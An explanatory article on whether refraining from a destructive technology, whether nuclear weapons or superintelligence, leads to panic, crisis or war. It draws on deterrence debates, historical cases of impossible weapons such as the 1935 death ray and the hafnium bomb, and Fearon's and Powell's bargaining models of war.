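# Whether holding back a dangerous technology causes chaos or war

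## What does it mean to say that not building a weapon causes chaos or war?

Governments able to build a destructive new technology have sometimes considered going without it. American officials argued over the hydrogen bomb in 1949, the British argued over their country's nuclear arsenal in the 1980s, and people are now having a similar argument about advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence, AGI, or superintelligence). Opponents of such a technology usually point to the damage it could do, and supporters often reply that going without it would do damage too, through panic, instability between states or war.

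A state holds back when it decides not to develop a technology it could build. Much of the nuclear debate is instead about whether to give up weapons that already exist. The two choices raise many of the same worries, but a state that disarms still knows how to build the weapons, and so do its rivals.

### The argument as its supporters make it

In January 1986 Bruce Kent, vice-chairman of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, asked the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, in a local newspaper what the country's nuclear weapons were for. He thought them immoral, useless against enemies without nuclear weapons, and suicidal to fire at the Soviet Union. Thatcher (1986) replied in *Open letter on nuclear disarmament* that they had kept the peace for over forty years. Aggressors start wars, she wrote, when they believe they can get what they want with acceptable losses, and British nuclear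 weapons made the losses intolerable. Preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains is called deterrence. She argued that a Soviet government that doubted whether the United States would fight for Western Europe might risk attacking Britain if Britain had no nuclear weapons of its own. She also thought that giving them up alone would expose the country to blackmail, though she was willing to see balanced and verified reductions.

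She made the same argument to Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher Tries to Ease Distrust on Space Arms* reported that she told a Kremlin banquet nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make the weapons. Gorbachev answered that such weapons could destroy civilization, and that it alarmed him to hear the West still call deterrence the only way to avert war.

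Forty years later, writers apply the nuclear argument to AI. *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, a May 2026 essay in Quillette, classes nuclear weapons and superintelligence as developments that bring huge benefits and a high risk of extinction. It argues that abolishing nuclear weapons would be catastrophic because the prospect of mutual destruction has kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945. Without Russia's arsenal, it suggests, NATO might now be at war with Russia over Ukraine. The essay then claims that abstaining from superintelligence is undesirable "for the same reason", but the harm it describes there is mostly lost cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, not war. It says the death toll could pass a billion but shows no calculation. War comes up in the AI half only in a remark that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run two of the leading AI companies,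 think the West cannot cede this advantage to its opponents.

American politicians make the military case more directly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down. President Trump responded that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the lead to China would be a national security threat. In April Palantir, an American company that supplies software to armed forces, had published a manifesto predicting that AI would replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence. Palantir wrote that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons (Fortune, 2026). It also took for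 granted that someone would build these weapons, and asked only who would build them and for what purpose (Euronews, 2026).

### Four claims inside the argument

These statements mix four claims. A person can accept any one and reject the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The broadest claim is that the absence of the technology does harm in itself, even if nobody cheats or fights over it. *The Terrible Magic of Nuclear Deterrence*, in the Washington Free Beacon, is the purest example. It imagines every nuclear weapon disappearing overnight and argues that the weapons prevent war between the major powers, though it also gives the American-led international order some of the credit. Evidence for the claim would therefore have to show that rivals fight more often, or more destructively, when neither has the weapon than when both do, after allowing for alliances, trade and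 everything else that changed in 1945. A long peace between rivals who both lacked the weapon would count against the claim, and so would a weapon that physics ruled out and whose absence did no harm. The world already lacks superintelligence, so anyone who makes this claim about it has to name a future danger that only superintelligence could hold off.

Politicians more often mean that one-sided restraint, in which one state holds back while its rivals remain free to go ahead, invites attack or coercion. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, warned that if the United States alone renounced the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union could easily end up as the only state that had one. The claim holds only if a rival would go ahead regardless and could use sole possession for conquest or threats. Cases in which armed rivals attacked or extorted unarmed states would support it, provided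 that having the weapon would have prevented the harm. States that went without and stayed safe would weaken it, although the states that gave up their weapons may have been the ones that were already safe (a selection effect).

It is hard to judge whether a rival would go ahead regardless, since rivals react to each other. In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. In a small example from Thatcher's letter, the Soviet Union was improving its defences against ballistic missiles. This looked like protection to Moscow, but it weakened the British deterrent, so Britain ordered Trident, a new missile system, to get through the defences. An arms race is a stronger case, in which two rivals build up their forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* traces one in the 1930s. German rearmament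 drew Britain and France into rearming from 1935, and by 1937 Europe was in a spiral that none of the governments knew how to stop. Even Senator McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee and pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, agreed that arms races lead to war.

The effect of restraint depends heavily on the rival's motives. Restraint may calm a rival that builds weapons mainly out of fear, but it lets one that builds them to dominate, as Hitler did, arm itself unopposed.

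When rivals agree to hold back together, by treaty or informal understanding, they can't easily be accused of naivety about each other. Critics instead claim that such agreements break down at the worst moment. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of deterrence theory, described how this might happen in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He compared nuclear disarmament to the situation of Switzerland, which he said has no real army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. The United States needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but a former nuclear power might need only weeks, and Schelling said enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Every responsible government would therefore have to assume that others had kept some. Once a major war looked likely, all of them would rush to rebuild. The first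 to finish might bomb its rivals' weapons plants or demand their surrender under nuclear threat, and each government would regard its own actions as self-defence.

This is the fear of breakout, that a state will leave or cheat on an agreed limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond. Schelling suggested that former nuclear powers could address this by letting it be known that they would promptly match any rearmament, or by agreeing in a crisis to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argued that Schelling relied too heavily on the idea that a state with a handful of bombs could rule the world until somebody matched them. If a few bombs cannot win a war, states have much less reason to rush to build them. Cases where a state gained by quitting or cheating on a treaty would be evidence for the claim. Agreements that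 held through serious crises, or inspections that caught cheating in time for others to respond, would be evidence against it.

In the AI debate, it is easy to confuse one-sided restraint with agreed restraint. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) covers both. Opponents of an American slowdown say it would let Chinese companies speed past. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants a freeze negotiated with China, under which neither country would train or release new models until both could ensure that leading AI stays under human control. The opponents' objection applies to her proposal only if China refuses or cheats. China may well refuse. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China called the American companies' slowdown proposals a Cold War tactic, so even an offer of restraint can look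 hostile to the other side.

The remaining claim is that denial provokes a fight. Denial means keeping a technology from others by export controls, sanctions, sabotage or force. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence concede the risk. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that countries in the ban might have to use military force against a country that pressed ahead. It urges them to say so in advance to avoid miscalculation.

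Denial can also be peaceful. Non-proliferation, the effort to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, rests largely on a treaty in which most states agreed to go without them and the recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The violent extreme of denial is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. On History News Network's account, Hitler concluded in 1939 that Germany's rivals had more resources and would gain from delay, and he attacked Poland at the risk of a general war. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that the state believes is imminent. Governments in 1914 were under pressure to pre-empt because one that waited while its neighbour mobilized could expect to lose. Mobilization by rail was also difficult and dangerous to stop once it had begun, as Schelling explained in a passage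 of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints.

Wars that began as attempts to halt a weapons programme would support the claim about denial, and programmes that ended through pressure or bargaining without war would weaken it. But denial can also occur without restraint, because a state that is racing ahead has reasons to keep its rivals from catching up, and they have reasons to stop it.

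### What "chaos" covers

People who predict chaos may mean any of several outcomes, which differ in gravity and in how easily anyone could measure them.

Public panic is the mildest and least documented of these outcomes. It means a population acting on fear, for example by hoarding food or fleeing cities. Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* comes closest to predicting it, suggesting that mere rumours of an AGI might make humanity "go berserk". The trigger in that essay is a company close to building one, and its main question is how Russia and China would behave. When Johnson told Americans in September 2026 that nobody needed to panic, he was calming fears of AI. Neither source describes a public that panics because a technology is missing.

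A crisis between states is a confrontation that raises the chance of war but may end without one, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Schelling mainly predicted crises for a disarmed world. He argued that every crisis would become a nuclear crisis, because each government would have to wonder who was rebuilding nuclear weapons. War is the easiest outcome to measure, by counting wars and deaths.

The last outcome is defeat, with or without a war. Examples include the blackmail Thatcher described and the surrender demand in Schelling's scenario. War statistics are a poor guide to this outcome because a state that gives in to a threat is recorded as being at peace. Someone who says that one-sided restraint is dangerous may be predicting submission without any fighting, and a low count of wars would not refute that prediction.

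Some drawbacks of holding back fit none of these categories because they aren't forms of chaos or war, though they may be good reasons to keep building. One is the lost cures described in Quillette. Smaller AI companies complain of another. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the lead of the few laboratories with the most computing power and money.

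### The right comparison

All four claims compare two worlds. A fair test compares a world in which states hold back with one in which someone builds the technology, including the dangers that result from building it. In 2009, Schelling complained that hardly any advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons had asked why a world without them should be safer than a world with some. He pointed out that there were no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet a world war began and the bomb was built during it.

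Supporters of building a weapon can make the same mistake by listing the dangers of going without it and treating the armed world as safe. Schelling compared a disarmed world at its most nervous with relations between the nuclear powers that he described as quiet. But the armed world has had false alarms too. In 1983 an automated Soviet system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and in 1995 Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a nuclear launch. Both examples come from Quillette, which supports keeping the weapons.

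To save lives on average, nuclear weapons must make great-power war much less likely, because they also make it far deadlier. Quillette estimates that a third world war without nuclear weapons might kill more than ninety million people, and calls this "nuclear-level devastation". Elsewhere the same essay says that a great-power war with thermonuclear weapons could kill billions. Suppose the nuclear toll is two billion. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a great-power war in a world without nuclear weapons and *q* the yearly chance in a world with them. The weapons then save lives on average only if *q* × 2,000 million is less than *p* × 90 million, so *q* has to be below about one twenty-second of *p*. If *p* were 2 per cent, *q* would have to be below 0.09 per cent. Nuclear weapons may have reduced the chance of war that much. This rough calculation leaves out smaller wars and the possibility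 that worried Schelling most, that states at war would rebuild the bomb.

Quillette's figure of a billion deaths from giving up superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would arrive and cure people. The essay also says that superintelligence may eventually destroy everyone, but accepts that risk because the benefits would come sooner. This is a real argument, but it is about how to weigh present lives against future ones. Building may also carry the risk that its supporters attribute to restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilizing AI development could raise the odds of great-power conflict.

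The alternative to restraint also differs from case to case. When one state holds back alone, the comparison is between a world where only its rival has the technology and one where both do. When rivals hold back together, it is between a pact that may fail and an open race. A state can also slow down without stopping. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, examines this option by weighing the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of losing the lead. He defines slowing down as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He finds that the United States could do this and keep its lead, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. That puts it several years ahead, whereas its lead in research is only a few months. He assumes that going slower makes AI safer, so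 he estimates how much a slowdown would reduce the US lead, but not how much it would improve safety.

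## If a weapon turned out to be impossible, would its absence do harm?

Suppose physicists proved that a much-feared weapon could never work. Every state would then lack it without having chosen to. The broadest of the four claims, that a weapon's absence does harm in itself, implies that there would be harm in this case too.

### Three worlds

The test compares three worlds. In the first, the weapon is physically impossible and everybody knows it. In the second, all the major powers could build the weapon, but none does. In the third, only one state builds it.

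States have the same arsenals whether a weapon is impossible to build or they all choose not to build it, so any harm caused by its absence alone must occur in both cases. If a harm occurs only when states hold back, it must come from something that differs between the cases: what other states might do, what they believe about one another, or how somebody enforces the restraint.

A fission bomb, for example, works because each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. If nuclei released too few neutrons to keep this going, the United States and the Soviet Union would have faced each other in 1950 with the same tanks, aircraft and allies as in a world where both could build the bomb but chose not to. If the lack of a nuclear threat would have led the Soviet army to invade Western Europe, then, other things being equal, it would have invaded in both worlds. But the scramble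 to rebuild that Schelling predicted could happen only in the world where the bomb could be built. Strauss feared a third case, in which only Moscow had the hydrogen bomb.

When everybody holds back, the total harm is *A* + *B*, where *A* is the harm from the weapon's absence and *B* is the harm added by the possibility of building it. When nobody can build the weapon, only *A* remains. *B* can be negative, because a state that could assemble bombs within weeks may deter an attacker even while it has none. If bombs were impossible, the state would lose that protection.

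| Possible harm | Nobody can build it | Everybody holds back | One state builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war that the weapon would have deterred | Yes | Yes | Yes, between states without it |
| Secret building, or a rush to build in a crisis | No | Yes | Yes, as others try to catch up |
| Threats from a sole possessor | No | Only if someone breaks out | Yes |
| Fighting over inspection or enforcement | No | Yes | Yes, if others try to disarm it |

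Governments have seldom known at the start whether a weapon was possible, so the real cases also show how they behave while they are unsure.

### Britain's death ray, 1935

In the mid-1930s Britain feared German bombers and had little defence against them. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, an Air Ministry official told his director, H. E. Wimperis, in a memo that without new scientific help with air defence, Britain would probably lose any war that began in the next ten years. Wimperis set up a scientific committee under the chemist Henry Tizard. Reports from Germany suggested that scientists there had a deadly weapon based on high-powered radio waves, according to the Royal Society (2019). The committee asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the government's Radio Research Station at Slough, whether such a "death ray" was feasible. According to Gizmodo, he and his assistant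 Arnold Wilkins also had to consider whether a rival could already have built one.

Calculations ruled out a radio beam that could disable a pilot. *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999) explains that the aim was to raise his body temperature by at least 2°C. With a simple aerial, this would have taken a transmitter delivering about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large modern power stations. Elaborate aerials could have focused the beam and reduced the requirement, but only to hundreds of kilowatts at wavelengths of a few metres, which no country could then produce. The operators would have been in more danger than the pilot. The apparatus would also probably have been too massive to turn, so pilots could have flown round the beam.

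The same calculations suggested that radio could detect aircraft, since an aircraft in a radio beam sends some of the energy back. Wilkins treated a bomber with a 25-metre wingspan as an aerial tuned to a 50-metre wavelength and placed it 6 kilometres up and 6 kilometres away. He calculated that an ordinary short-wave broadcasting transmitter, with about 15 amperes in its aerial, would produce an echo on the ground of around a tenth of a millivolt per metre, which existing receivers could pick up. According to Purbeck Radar, by the Tizard Committee's first meeting, on 28 January 1935, the two men had reported that a death ray would not work and that detection should.

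The Air Ministry made £10,000 available for experiments. On 26 February a Heyford bomber flew near the BBC transmitter at Daventry while a receiver in a van picked up the radio waves it reflected. Twenty radar stations were working along the English coast by Easter 1939.

None of these accounts describes any panic or crisis caused by the discovery that nobody could build a death ray. The finding removed one reason for fear, because Germany would have needed as much power for the weapon as Britain. A promising calculation would have been more alarming, since Britain would have had to wonder how far the Germans had got.

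The death ray case has two weaknesses as a test. First, Wilkins thought the principle was sound but the power was out of reach, so the weapon was impossible for engineers in 1935 but perhaps not for later ones. Second, Britain still needed a defence against bombers. If the calculations had not led to radar, the country might have badly felt the lack of a death ray, although the danger would have come from German aircraft, not from the weapon's absence.

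When war broke out in 1939, neither side had a death ray. To blame the war on this absence, someone would have to show that working death rays would have kept Hitler from attacking Poland. Without that, the case should not be counted as evidence that the lack of a weapon leads to war.

### Argentina's fusion claim, 1951

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, an émigré physicist with a secret laboratory on Huemul Island in Patagonia, had produced controlled nuclear fusion. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases the energy that powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb. Perón promised electricity, not a weapon, but Richter told the press that he understood the secret of the hydrogen bomb and that Perón had forbidden work on it.

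Scientists mostly laughed at the announcement, though it might have been expected to frighten foreign governments. More than two weeks later they were still calling the invention "the baloney bomb", according to Time's *Energy of the Pampas*. Perón meanwhile made plans around it. Papers Past's *Atom Power in Industry* reports that he told reporters on the island that Argentina would have plenty of cheap atomic power when "the next war" had exhausted industry everywhere else.

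Perón was on bad terms with Argentina's leading physicists and had not asked their opinion. In September 1952 he finally sent a committee to the island. One member, José Balseiro, estimated that fusion required about 40 million kelvin, at least 400 times the temperature of Richter's electric arc, which reached 100,000 at most. *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive* (Luzuriaga, 2005) translates part of the report by another member, the engineer Mario Bancora, who identified the apparatus as a "singing arc", a circuit about fifty years old that early radio engineers had used. The arc gave off ultraviolet light and strong electromagnetic disturbances, which set off the Geiger counters that Richter relied on to detect nuclear reactions. Bancora built a similar arc in his own laboratory and got the same signals from a counter 1.5 metres away.

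Two more physicists reviewed the findings and agreed. In November 1952 soldiers occupied the site, which had three hundred workers, according to Physics Today. The project's cost is uncertain. An estimate from the time was 62.5 million pesos, about $15 million. Mayo (2004), in *More on the Value of Ronald Richter’s Work*, puts it at $300 million or more in mid-1950s money. Other accounts give the same $300 million, but in 2003 dollars. That would be only about three times the original estimate after inflation, so Mayo's figure is probably too high.

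Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist, did not believe the false report, but it set him thinking about how to confine a gas hot enough for fusion. Hammett (2024) records that Spitzer presented his ideas to the US Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May 1951 and had $50,000 for a year's work by July. *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations*, from the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, traces the American fusion programme to this episode. The report of a device that did not work started a small, peaceful international competition, as the news also helped Soviet researchers win funding and British researchers used the American projects to press for money of their own.

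Argentina suffered from believing in the machine. Mayo, who studied physics there at the time, says the affair did considerable damage to science and engineering in the universities, because Richter used up money and trained no students. If Perón had never met Richter, Argentina would still have lacked fusion power but would have kept its money.

Huemul is a narrower test than the death ray because fusion is possible. The committee ruled out only one man's device, and fusion research continued elsewhere after the project closed.

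### The hafnium bomb, about 1998 to 2006

The hafnium bomb is the closest case to a rivalry over an impossible weapon. An isomer is an atomic nucleus that can hold extra energy for a long time before releasing it as gamma rays. One hafnium isomer stores 2.45 million electronvolts (MeV) per nucleus and has a half-life of 31 years. Gram for gram, it holds more energy than chemical explosives but less than the material in a fission bomb.

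In January 1999 Carl Collins and his colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that they had sped up the hafnium isomer's decay with X-rays from a dental machine. If something could release all the isomer's energy at once, hafnium might make a new class of bomb.

American officials soon began to worry about Russia. The physicist Peter Zimmerman was about to become chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency when an intelligence official briefed him on hafnium. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Zimmerman writes that the official told him the Russians had shown interest in isomers and were probably far ahead. The main evidence was a large, expensive Russian site whose purpose nobody knew. The reasoning was that the Russians were interested in isomers and were spending money in secret, so they were probably developing isomers at the site. This reminded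 Zimmerman of a British intelligence paper, written after the Second World War, which warned that other powers would experiment with carrier pigeons if Britain did not.

The scientific case was weak from the start. The Texas group had reported a rise of a few per cent in gamma rays at two energies, less than three standard deviations above the background. For the rise to be real, the nuclei would have had to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than nuclear theory allowed, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). Zimmerman asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the American government, to review the claim. JASON called the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and recommended repeating it with a far stronger X-ray source.

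Researchers from three national laboratories tested Collins's claim at Argonne, near Chicago, with X-rays more than 100,000 times as intense as his. They found no faster decay, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001) said the results strongly contradicted the original claim. Collins objected that aluminium in their target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that mattered. The researchers repeated the experiment without aluminium in 2002 and again found no faster decay. Collins, now using a synchrotron in Japan, continued to report positive results.

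A bomb would have failed even if Collins had been right. By his own figures, only about one in 600 atoms ionized by the X-rays released its stored energy. Six hundred X-ray photons of 10,000 electronvolts each carry a total of 6 MeV, but they would have released only 2.45 MeV. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist on a Pentagon panel about hafnium, allowed for a target that was only half isomer and put the energy actually needed at 16 MeV. An explosion would therefore need a chain reaction, with the gamma rays from each decay triggering further decays. Herrmannsfeldt calculated that this was impossible because the gamma rays would lose too much energy in the surrounding material. The JASON reviewers added that even if a chain reaction could start, the hafnium would blow itself apart too early.

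The programme continued after these findings. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, set up Herrmannsfeldt's panel at the end of 2002 to study how to make the isomer in quantity. It budgeted $30 million for hafnium over two years and later cut this by about half. Herrmannsfeldt begged the panel's chairman to invite someone from the Argonne team to its first meeting, where Collins was to speak. The chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive". In *Superbomb* (2006), written to accompany her book on the affair, the journalist Sharon Weinberger recalls that at the height of the affair the State Department was demanding briefings and the CIA was looking into hafnium.

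Congress eventually barred the Defense Department from spending money on isomers. The Energy Department then supported another triggering experiment, but Zimmerman says the results never appeared. There is still some doubt about whether X-rays can trigger the isomer at all, but very little doubt about a bomb, which would not work even if Collins's numbers were right.

The State Department put isomer weapons on its export control list. Officials accepted that such weapons were impossible at present, but noted that less than seven years had passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima. Some supporters said that an isomer bomb would not count as a nuclear weapon, so the United States could test one despite the test ban treaties. The department's lawyers rejected this. Herrmannsfeldt was certain that the bomb could not work, but worried about how the Pentagon's publicity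 might affect countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

The mistaken belief that a hafnium bomb might work produced some of the behaviour expected of a real arms competition, including alarm about a rival's lead, military research spending and export controls. None of these accounts describes any harm from the lack of a hafnium bomb once that belief faded. The test therefore has to assume that everybody knows the weapon is impossible, because otherwise harm caused by a mistaken belief would look like harm caused by the weapon's absence.

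### The X-ray laser, a doubtful case

In the 1980s Livermore physicists worked on Excalibur, a laser that would have used a nuclear explosion to fire beams of X-rays at Soviet missiles. They never produced a working weapon, but that doesn't prove it was impossible.

But failing to build something does not prove it impossible. A project may also end because the engineering is too hard for its time, the money runs out or the enemy it was meant for disappears. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) lists Excalibur among cases where people may have failed to pursue a technology that would have served their interests, but says it has not investigated the case. That classification suggests that somebody could have built the weapon.

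Physicists had a calculation showing why the hafnium bomb would fail, but no one has settled whether the X-ray laser was impossible or merely difficult. If it was impossible, its absence is the same kind of evidence as the hafnium bomb's. If it was merely difficult, states could have pursued it since the 1980s and did not, so its absence may reflect restraint or cost. Until someone settles the physics, its absence supports neither conclusion.

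### Limits of the test

No state can ever build an impossible weapon, and nobody has to send inspectors to check. A government's decision not to build a workable weapon doesn't stop other states from building it, and inspectors are needed to confirm that the government is complying. The government can also reverse its decision, and its rivals know this. The calm that followed the end of the hafnium programme is therefore no evidence that states would stay calm if they had agreed not to build a weapon that worked.

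If a weapon takes huge, conspicuous factories and years of work to build, rivals who use inspections to watch for the factories are almost as safe as if the weapon were impossible. They are much less safe if a state could have the weapon ready within weeks, as Schelling feared former nuclear powers could.

Supporters of deterrence can reasonably object that a world without a weapon might be very violent, even if physics made the weapon impossible. A disease still kills people when no cure is possible, and the wars a weapon would have prevented still happen when the weapon can't exist. The test shows where a harm comes from, but not how large *A* is. Whether nuclear weapons prevented wars is a historical question.

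This objection does change what supporters need to prove. The absence of a weapon can't start a war by itself, because somebody must also have a grievance, an ambition or a fear to fight over. Its absence can only mean one less restraint on them. People who say that going without the weapon would bring war therefore need to explain who would fight and why the weapon would have stopped them, which a general prediction of chaos doesn't do. Thatcher gave such an explanation when she described a Soviet government tempted to attack.

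People may also have spent money or made plans because they expected a weapon to arrive. Perón's Argentina lost both, and a government that cut its army because it expected a new weapon to replace soldiers could lose much more. These losses are real even if the weapon was never possible, but they come from expecting it, and a government that learned the truth early enough would avoid them. Watson-Watt and Wilkins gave their answer within weeks. In Argentina, secrecy and Perón's quarrel with the physicists delayed the answer until a year and a half after the announcement, and DARPA kept spending after two negative experiments.

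The cases are also small, because no government had built its defence around a death ray or a hafnium bomb, and their absence left existing alliances and war plans unchanged. Nuclear weapons have been part of such plans for decades, so abolishing them would be a far bigger change than never having had them.

### Which claims survive

The claim that a weapon's absence does harm is wrong as a general rule. The world has gone without death rays and hafnium bombs, and nobody has traced a panic, a crisis or a war to the lack of them. The narrower claim that a particular weapon would prevent a particular kind of war could still be true, but its supporters have to argue for it separately for each weapon.

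The test does not rule out the other three claims. One-sided restraint invites attack only if a rival can build what the other side has given up. An agreement can break down only if someone can break it, and nobody needs to stop a rival from acquiring a weapon that cannot exist. The hafnium affair comes close to an exception, since the United States put export controls on an impossible weapon, but it did so in case the weapon became possible.

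The comparison also helps identify what a supporter of building the weapon is worried about. Suppose the supporter learned that the weapon could never work for anyone. A supporter who would be relieved is worried about rivals, and better inspection or a credible promise to match any cheating might address that worry. A supporter who would be dismayed thinks the world needs the weapon, and no amount of inspection would help. The same test applies to advanced AI. A politician who fears losing the lead to China should welcome proof that superintelligence is impossible, while someone hoping superintelligence will cure Alzheimer's would be disappointed.

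## How could holding back lead to war?

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so governments that can foresee its likely result should prefer to settle on similar terms, even when they have something to fight over. Anyone who says that holding back leads to war has to explain why the governments would fail to settle.

### Why a bargain should beat a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) illustrated the puzzle with an example. Two players can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

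The same reasoning works for states. Suppose states A and B are disputing something worth 1, such as a province. A would win a war with probability *p*, but A would lose *a* from the fighting itself and B would lose *b*. A expects *p* − *a* from war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so it prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. This range has width *a* + *b*, so there is always room for a deal if fighting causes any losses. With even odds and losses of 0.1 each, A's share can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

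By this reasoning, the weakness caused by one-sided restraint leads to a worse bargain but not, on its own, to war. If A acquires a weapon that B has forgone, and A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range of settlements both prefer to war moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, but its width stays the same. B has to accept worse terms, but A has no more need to fight for them than before. Coe and Dalton write in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* that the theory implies extra arms embolden one state exactly as much as they deter its opponents.

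Thatcher's argument for deterrence also fits the model. A weapon that makes war far more destructive raises the costs *a* and *b*. If each rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the range at even odds widens to between 0.1 and 0.9, so governments can misjudge each other by much more without fighting. Giving up such a weapon narrows the range again, which doesn't cause a war but makes the other causes more dangerous.

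### Why bargaining fails

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight, and a third that he thought possible but weak.

The first cause is private information combined with a reason to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies but could not safely correct the Russians. They would not have believed a boast about Japanese troops, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. Russia kept refusing to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to fight.

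But better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain spent the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war once it was confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Powell thinks Britain and Germany would eventually have fought even if neither had been uncertain about the other.

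Fearon's other main reason is the commitment problem. A state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit power it gains later, because no court can enforce it. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war with them.

The weaker reason is that the two sides may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. For example, the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold at a time. Fearon thought states could usually solve this problem with payments or concessions on other issues. Powell goes further, arguing that the two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as a war but none of the damage. But the loser might ignore the result, so this is a commitment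 problem too.

### A rival about to grow stronger

A new weapon creates a commitment problem when it causes a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose state A's chance of beating state B is *p1* this year and will be *p2* from next year, when A's new weapon is ready. The prize is worth 1 every year, and both states value a gain next year at *d* times the same gain now. A war settles the dispute for good, and its damage lowers A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b* every year from then on. Powell gives a general condition for bargaining to break down, which can be derived for this case in four steps.

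1. If B attacks now, it expects 1 − *p1* − *b* every year. Adding up all the discounted years gives (1 − *p1* − *b*) / (1 − *d*).
2. If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. From next year A can get *p2* − *a* a year by fighting, so it will never settle for less. That leaves B at most 1 − *p2* + *a* a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*(1 − *p2* + *a*) / (1 − *d*).
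4. B attacks if the total in step 1 is larger than the total in step 3. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and simplifying gives *d* × *p2* − *p1* > *b* + *d* × *a*.

B attacks when the power shift (the left side) is larger than the cost of war (the right side). The table uses *d* = 0.9, *p1* = 0.3 and costs of 0.1 each.

| A's later chance, *p2* | Power shift, *d* × *p2* − *p1* | Cost of war, *b* + *d* × *a* | B's total if it attacks | B's best total if it waits |
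|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 (no weapon) | −0.03 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

In the top row, both states would be better off with a deal that gave B 0.65 of the prize every year. B would get more than the 0.6 a year it expects from war, and A would get 0.35 instead of 0.2. But from next year A could get 0.7 a year by fighting, so it would have no reason to stick to 0.35. B knows this and attacks while it is still the stronger side.

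Peace in the middle row depends on who sets the terms. The calculation assumes that A, once stronger, takes only what it could have won by fighting. In Fearon's version, A makes the demands and takes everything that B would not fight to keep. The right side of the condition then shrinks to *b*(1 − *d*), which is 0.01 here, and B attacks in the middle row as well. The bottom row is peaceful in both versions. If *p2* equals *p1*, the left side is never above zero, so B has no motive for preventive war.

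In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, so B need not expect A ever to attack. The growth of Russian military power alarmed German leaders in 1914, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading anyone. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. He notes that the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so preventive thinking probably made them more willing to risk war without being enough to cause it.

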